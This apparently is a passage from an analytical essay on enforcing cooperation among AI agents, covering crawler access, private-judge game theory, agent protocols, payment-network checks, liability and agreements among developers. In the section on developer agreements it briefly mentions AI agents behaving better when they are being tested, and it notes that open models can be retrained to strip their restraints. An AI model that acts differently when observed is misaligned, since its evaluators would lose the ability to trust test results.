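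**Paid access** lets a site charge crawlers instead of refusing them. Cloudflare began testing a system in which a site sets a price per request, the crawler receives the page only if it agrees to pay, and Cloudflare handles the payment. This restores an immediate exchange, but only with crawlers that Cloudflare can detect, and only if the site can do without those that refuse to pay. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare describes small sites as having to choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. A developer that also controls a large share of search traffic can get pages on terms that a site would refuse from anyone else.

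**Lawsuits** bring back a central authority, but they are slow, and the victim has to know whom to sue. A robots.txt file may also carry little legal weight. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally bypassed a technical protection by ignoring robots.txt. The judge found that the file doesn't control access. Claims on other grounds, such as copyright infringement, don't depend on that point.

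### What the victim can withhold

A BitTorrent client can punish a defector within seconds because the defector still needs most of the file. The client doesn't have to identify the defector, since it can measure what arrives over the connection. By contrast, a website sends a whole article in response to one request, and the crawler's operator can use that copy indefinitely. The site's owner discovers the violation later, if at all, and must then recognise the same operator behind a new name and address to refuse the next request. Refusing access works best for sites whose content loses value quickly, such as prices or news, because a crawler has to keep coming back.

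Developers' interests also conflict far more in web crawling than in file sharing. BitTorrent's developers all needed healthy swarms, and one user's copy of a file took nothing away from another's. An AI company that answers questions from a publisher's articles may take the publisher's readers, so the two compete for the same income. AI companies also compete with one another. A company that respects every site's refusal to be crawled has less material than a competitor that doesn't, and sites that resent the competitor's crawling shut out both companies.

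## Intermediaries, shared standards and agreements among developers

Private BitTorrent trackers and content-delivery networks are intermediaries, meaning private bodies that can sanction only those who need their service. The firms using the loading dock could hire a company as an intermediary to run the shared calendar and cancel unused bookings. An agent that hoarded slots would then lose them, even though the company had no power over the agent itself. This works only if the firms have a reason to use and pay for the service, and the company has a reason to run it honestly.

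### A judge without police

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) showed in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* how such a body can work without force. They modelled a private judge at the medieval fairs of Champagne, where merchants from distant towns traded with people they might never meet again. The judge keeps records and decides disputes, but he can't seize goods or imprison anyone. Each dealing in the model has five steps.

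1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee to find out whether its partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two traders cooperate or defect.
3. A trader whose partner cheated can take the case to the judge at some further cost, but only if it paid the fee in step 1.
4. If the judge finds for the victim, he orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat can refuse to pay. The judge then records an unpaid judgment.

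Traders cooperate if both have paid the fee and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise both defect.

Suppose the fee is 0.1, the damages are 2 and the other payoffs are the same as in the dock example. A trader in good standing then gets 1.9 per round, and one with an unpaid judgment gets 1. A trader that skips the fee can't sue, and its partner knows this and defects, so skipping the fee saves 0.1 but loses 1. A victim will sue if suing costs less than the 2 it would recover. A cheat gains 1 and then owes 2. If it refused to pay, it would lose 0.9 in every later round, or 0.9δ/(1 − δ) in total. It therefore pays if that loss is at least 2, which means δ must be at least about 0.69.

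This threshold is the same for ten traders or ten thousand, whereas agents relying on private memory in a group of 1,000 needed a δ of 0.999. Second-order free riding also disappears, because a trader consults the judge to protect itself and loses nothing by refusing to cooperate with a debtor.

The damages must be at least 1, or cheating is profitable, and at most 0.9δ/(1 − δ), or a cheat would rather lose its good standing than pay. The upper limit is 8.1 when δ is 0.9, but only 1.35 when δ is 0.6, so the victim then recovers less than it lost. When δ is 0.5, the limit is 0.9, so no award works. An agent that its owner starts for a single purchase will never pay, unless the judge records the debt under the owner's name. The model also assumes that the judge can identify who cheated and that debtors can't return under new names.

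### What keeps the judge honest

A trader with an unpaid judgment would pay to hide it. If the judge falsely reports that the trader has none, the next partner cooperates and the trader gets 3 instead of 1, so it could offer a bribe of almost 2. With δ at 0.9, if the judge's fee of 0.1 is all profit and only the cheated partner stops consulting him, he loses 0.9 in future fees, so he does better by taking the bribe. If ten traders left, he would lose 9 and refuse it. With a fee of 0.25, he would refuse it even if only the cheated partner left, so a lower fee makes a judge easier to bribe. Milgrom and colleagues likewise found that the judge can stay honest in equilibrium if he earns enough from future business.

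The judge could also threaten to report a debt that doesn't exist. With δ at 0.9, such a report would deprive an honest trader of 8.1, so extortion could bring in more than bribes for hiding real debts. A trader might still refuse to pay, because one payment could lead to further demands. The trader could also go to another judge, if its partners consult that judge too.

If the judge uses software to sign every verdict and answer, some false answers become easier to prove, because a signed statement that a trader has no debts can contradict a signed verdict against that trader. But the signatures don't show whether the judge decided a case correctly.

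### Why middle-sized groups may do worst

Dixit's *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (2003) models traders spaced around a circle. Trade with distant partners offers larger gains, but news of cheating is less likely to travel over longer distances. Without outside enforcement, everyone trades honestly only if the circle is small enough. In larger circles, traders cheat distant partners, and the range within which they stay honest is likely to shrink as the circle grows. One reason is that each trader then meets its neighbours less often, so it has less to lose if they stop trusting it.

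Outside enforcement can make everybody honest, but it is worth its cost only in large groups. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 per round to each firm, word of mouth sustains it among up to 50 firms, and a judge costs 100 per round however many firms use him. A group of 50 doesn't need the judge. In a group of 200, each firm pays 0.5 and still gains 0.5. A group of 75 is too large for word of mouth, and each firm would have to pay 1.33 for a judge, which is more than cooperation is worth to it.

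Both limits may differ for software agents. Agents can exchange long blacklists with almost no effort, which lets larger groups manage without a judge. But they can also take new names easily, which lowers the size at which a group needs a judge. Shared standards reduce the cost of setting up a judge, so smaller groups can afford one.

Distance in Dixit's model could also represent differences between agents. A haulier's agent may gain most from dealing with the agent of a very different kind of business, but the two are less likely to keep compatible records or know the same agents.

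### How private the medieval institutions were

Historians disagree about whether the Champagne fairs worked without a state. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2012), Edwards and Ogilvie argue that public authorities were essential to the fairs' success because the counts of Champagne and other rulers provided security and courts. In *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2006), Sachs similarly found little evidence that merchants at an English fair made and enforced their own independent law.

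Scholars also disagree about how the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, kept their agents honest. Avner Greif described the traders as a coalition whose members refused to employ any agent who had cheated one of them. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the traders also used courts, and Greif has defended his reading of the traders' letters.

This weakens the best-known evidence that a private judge can succeed alone, though it doesn't affect the mathematics. The fairs are still an example of enforcement beyond a ruler's borders. Their wardens could threaten to bar all of a town's merchants from the fairs unless the town's courts made a local debtor pay. This threat put pressure on the debtor through people who had done nothing wrong, and excluding all of one developer's agents would work the same way.

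### What companies are building for agents

Chan and colleagues divide the infrastructure that agents need into three functions: attributing actions to someone, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm. By late 2026, companies had made more progress with the first two than with the third.

Communication standards have the widest support. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) hosts the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents pass tasks to one another. In October 2026, it announced that its portfolio had grown from three projects to ten within a year, with the latest from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba. The foundation says its purpose is to make agents work together across platforms, and its announcement contains nothing about sanctions. In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*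 (2026) reported that rival AI companies were working on agent protocols because they considered communication between agents essential. A shared protocol lets agents understand each other's promises but doesn't penalise an agent that breaks one.

The Legal Context Protocol adds evidence of what the agents agreed to. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that resolves commercial disputes, launched it in June 2026 with a technology company, Integra Ledger. Google, IBM and the payments company Circle were among the founding contributors, according to the association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

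Under the protocol described in the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent retrieves the terms of a transaction before committing and checks them against a cryptographic fingerprint. The payment carries the same fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy, so neither has to trust the other's records. At the dock, this would settle whether the haulier had promised delivery by six o'clock, but not when the lorry arrived.

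The association states that the Legal Context Protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable and never blocks a transaction. *Level 4* of the draft specification lists arbitration, escrow, reputation systems and deny lists as possible additions, and leaves the choice to the parties. The draft also warns that a signature doesn't settle whether an agent had the authority to bind its principal.

The protocol therefore lacks two features that made the private judge effective. Parties that don't use it don't automatically lose protection, and it keeps no shared list of those that have ignored a ruling. Businesses could supply both features by refusing to deal with agents that offer no verifiable terms or whose principals owe money under an earlier ruling.

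Payment networks are closer to being able to penalise agents. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, which runs the Alipay+ network, announced joint principles for checking agents. According to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, the scheme links each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation. The companies will share certification requirements and monitor agents after certifying them. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that each network keeps its own risk controls. An agent that Visa refuses might therefore still be able to pay through Ant.

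Ant has also taken on some of the risk. Its system gives agents a trust rating and offers merchants a money-back guarantee against risks specific to agents, according to The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa*. If Ant has to cover merchants' losses, it has a financial reason to rate agents carefully.

Card payments already have something like the judge's record. Banks that process payments for merchants have to check MATCH, a Mastercard list of merchants whose accounts other banks have closed for reasons such as fraud, before they take on a new merchant. An entry normally lasts five years. The listing makes it hard for a fraudulent merchant to accept cards again, and this penalty doesn't require Mastercard to have the power to imprison anyone.

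| Arrangement | What it does for agents | Links actions to someone? | Can it impose a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent | Lets them use tools and exchange tasks | Not its main purpose | No |
| Legal Context Protocol | Shows them the terms and preserves proof | Partly, through signed consent | Only through an arbitrator, court or other service that the parties choose |
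| Payment networks' joint checks | Helps networks recognise them | Yes | Yes, since each network can refuse payments |
| National identity standards, such as China's | Gives them a recognised identity | Yes | Only if a state or a service acts on the identity |

Losing payment access matters only to an agent that needs to pay or receive money through that network. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, argues more generally that an institution's sanctions work only if agents value what it controls. Bookings at the dock are free, so Visa has little influence over hoarding, while whoever runs the calendar has much more.

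Ghoroghi proposes a stronger form of control for buildings, in which an independent checker reviews the agents' commands before they reach the equipment. It blocks commands that break the rules, whoever built the agent. Because the rules are enforced at the shared equipment, the firms don't need access to one another's code. They still have to agree on who runs the checker, and Ghoroghi acknowledges that it can make mistakes and needs an appeals process.

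### Holding principals responsible

Ordinary law can also make defection expensive, since the principal has money to lose even if the agent doesn't. The American Arbitration Association points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model for state laws in the United States, allows electronic agents to form contracts even if no person reviewed the terms, so a firm can't escape a contract on that ground alone. A model law that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024 extends the same rule to trade across borders.

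Courts have also rejected attempts to treat software as a separate wrongdoer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

A market that Anthropic set up among its staff shows how much principals can contribute to enforcement. Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026) describes how 69 employees gave agents their preferences and a budget of $100 each. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then handed over the goods. The agents didn't need an enforcement system of their own because their principals worked for the same company and would see one another again, which agents acting for strangers couldn't count on.

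Like a deposit, liability deters poorly when violations are hard to detect. It also has several weaknesses of its own.

A firm that loses £20 because of a hoarded slot won't sue if suing costs £500. If a thousand firms lose money this way, the hoarder can gain a great deal without being sued. The Legal Context Protocol draft suggests that a trusted service check delivery before or around the time of payment when later disputes would cost too much.

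A company whose AI agent breaches an agreement can't pay damages of 50 units if its assets are only 5. If victims win compensation 30 per cent of the time, the company's expected loss is at most 1.5, so it still expects to profit from a breach that gains it 2. Larger damages don't help, but a deposit or compulsory insurance could, because the money exists before the breach.

**Foreign principals.** A court judgment from one country may be hard to collect in another. Arbitration helps because more than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, agreeing to enforce foreign arbitral awards. The victim still needs an arbitration agreement with the defendant, and the defendant must have assets within reach of a court that will enforce the award.

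**Anonymous principals.** A victim can't sue someone it can't identify, and an identifier that leads only to a blockchain wallet doesn't help.

Developers could be held liable instead. They are usually easier to find and have more money, and liability would give them a reason to stop customers from instructing agents to cheat. But a developer may have no way of knowing that a booking was dishonest, and strict liability could lead it to refuse legitimate requests.

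Existing product liability law often doesn't cover the losses that matter here. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it compensates individuals for harms such as injury and damage to private property, so a manufacturer whose lorries waited outside a half-empty dock would need a different legal claim. The directive also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

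Liability is hardest to apply to openly released models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or see how they use it, and they can retrain it to remove its restraints. The person running the agent remains liable, so the law works as usual if that person can be identified and can pay. If not, the victim can't turn to a second party with continuing control over the model.

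### Why developers might agree

Developers could instead agree to build agents that cooperate with one another. How hard this is depends on whether developers only need to make their agents compatible or also have to give up an advantage.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that agents with different ideas of an acceptable bargain may fail to agree even if both want a deal. It cites experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers were usually 42 to 48 per cent among students at Western universities, but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. AI agents that train separately may similarly learn different standards.

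Suppose two developers have to choose a rule about reserve slots. One prefers to ban them and the other to allow one per agent, but both want to avoid a conflict between their agents.

| | Second developer bans reserve slots | Second developer allows one |
|---|---|---|
| First developer bans reserve slots | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| First developer allows one | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Once two developers have chosen the same rule, neither gains by changing it alone, so the agreement is self-enforcing, but reaching it is harder. If one developer publishes its rule first, the other does best to follow. If they choose at the same time and neither gives way, they can end up in an equilibrium in which each picks its favourite rule two thirds of the time. They then choose different rules in five cases out of nine, and each gets an average payoff of 1.67, less than it would get by accepting the other's rule.

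The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that developers should settle such questions before their agents become more capable. Today's developers don't know which bargaining rule will favour them, so they have less reason to disagree. More capable agents might know exactly what each rule is worth to them, and would then have to bargain over which one to use. Developers could also coordinate by accident, for example by all using the same outside company's negotiation software.

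Developers could instead build a single joint system, which would leave no separate agents to come into conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this is preferable from an altruistic perspective but sees weak reasons for developers to prefer separate, compatible systems. A joint system would also replace an open system with a closed one and give its owners much of the power of a central authority.

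### The same dilemma one level up

An agreement to build considerate agents is different because each developer can gain by breaking it. Suppose each developer promises that its agents will book only the slots they need. A developer that secretly lets its agents hoard slots gets better results for its customers and may win business from the others. If every developer does this, the dock fills up again. The developers are in the same prisoner's dilemma that their agents faced, so their agreement needs its own enforcement.

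There is reason to expect commercial pressure against strict rules. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They also argue that how closely agents' markets connect to the wider economy is a collective property that no single actor can change. By the same reasoning, a developer that made its agents trade only under strict rules would lose customers without changing the market much.

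Still, the dilemma is easier to manage at this level. There are perhaps a dozen leading developers instead of millions of agents, they can't easily change their names, and they expect to compete for years. The main difficulty is noticing a violation soon enough. Suppose that a developer's agents can cheat for *k* rounds before the others notice and stop cooperating for good. With the dock's payoffs, it gains 1 in each of those rounds and then loses 1 in every round after that. The agreement holds if

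δ*ᵏ* ≥ 1/2.

If a round is a month and δ is 0.9, the others have to notice within six months. Independent tests could help, as long as agents don't behave better when someone is testing them.

A developer that retaliates by making all its agents defect against a rival's agents also punishes the rival's honest customers. Customers themselves can cause violations by rewriting their agents' instructions. Developers outside the agreement, and anyone running an openly released model, can take advantage of the members' restraint. Competition authorities might object if agents meant to avoid conflict stopped undercutting one another's prices.

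Recent agreements among AI companies give little reason to expect voluntary enforcement to work, though they concern safety and the pace of development rather than how agents treat one another. Mathur (2026), in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone*, describes the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 as a one-page voluntary document on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and wrote weeks later that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

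International rivalry adds to the difficulty. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an International Telecommunication Union initiative on identity for people and agents, said in the Global Times article *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) that China and the US needed constructive cooperation. She saw an opening in technical rules that let different companies' agents work together. Days before, the US government had ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Companies in both countries may be willing to use a common message format even if their governments prevent them from serving the same customers. A Chinese developer that has already lost a market also has less to lose there by breaking an agreement.

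### Several authorities or one

Reid and colleagues expect any governance of open systems to be polycentric, meaning that it comes from several independent bodies. A marketplace might check agents' identities while a payment network limits fraud, an arbitrator hears disputes and a court enforces the arbitrator's rulings. The long-lived commons that Ostrom studied had similar layers of governance.

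Supporters of overlapping authorities can point out that each body can concentrate on what it is able to observe, that one corrupt or mistaken body doesn't control everything, and that an agent can leave an intermediary that treats it badly. But how well this works depends on whether agents need the approval of every body or only one.

Suppose five intermediaries each wrongly reject 2 per cent of honest agents and catch 80 per cent of cheats, independently of one another. If an agent needs approval from all five, almost 10 per cent of honest agents fail at least one check. If it needs approval from only one, hardly any honest agents are shut out, but about two thirds of cheats find at least one intermediary that accepts them. Intermediaries can catch more cheats by sharing their blacklists. But if each automatically follows the others' decisions, an agent that one rejects by mistake is rejected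 by all five.

An intermediary may exclude an agent because it competes with the intermediary's own service and describe this as a security measure, as critics of gatekeepers fear. In September 2026, *‘Dogs and Cats Living Together’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Amazon had shut out Meta's shopping agent, having earlier tried to shut out Perplexity's. *The Open Agentic Web Challenge* (World Wide Agentic Web, 2026) warns that personal agents are largely confined to the platforms on which companies build them, and that this isolation could deepen without open standards. Open standards make it technically easier to switch, but they don't oblige a marketplace to admit anyone, so a dominant marketplace can adopt every standard and still refuse its competitors' agents.

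Others doubt that any private arrangement is enough. Intermediaries depend on courts to collect debts, protect deposits and uphold contracts, and the Champagne fairs may have relied more on public power than the model implies. Private bodies also have trouble restraining one another. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they identify gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions are in a position to close.

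That is a strong argument for having a state in the background, but a weaker one for leaving all enforcement to it. A court can't examine millions of small bookings, and no single state can reach every principal. An intermediary can act within seconds and across borders, wherever people want its service. But if a fraudulent haulier has already withdrawn the payment, a payment network can only refuse to deal with the haulier again. Forcing repayment takes a court with power over the haulier's assets.
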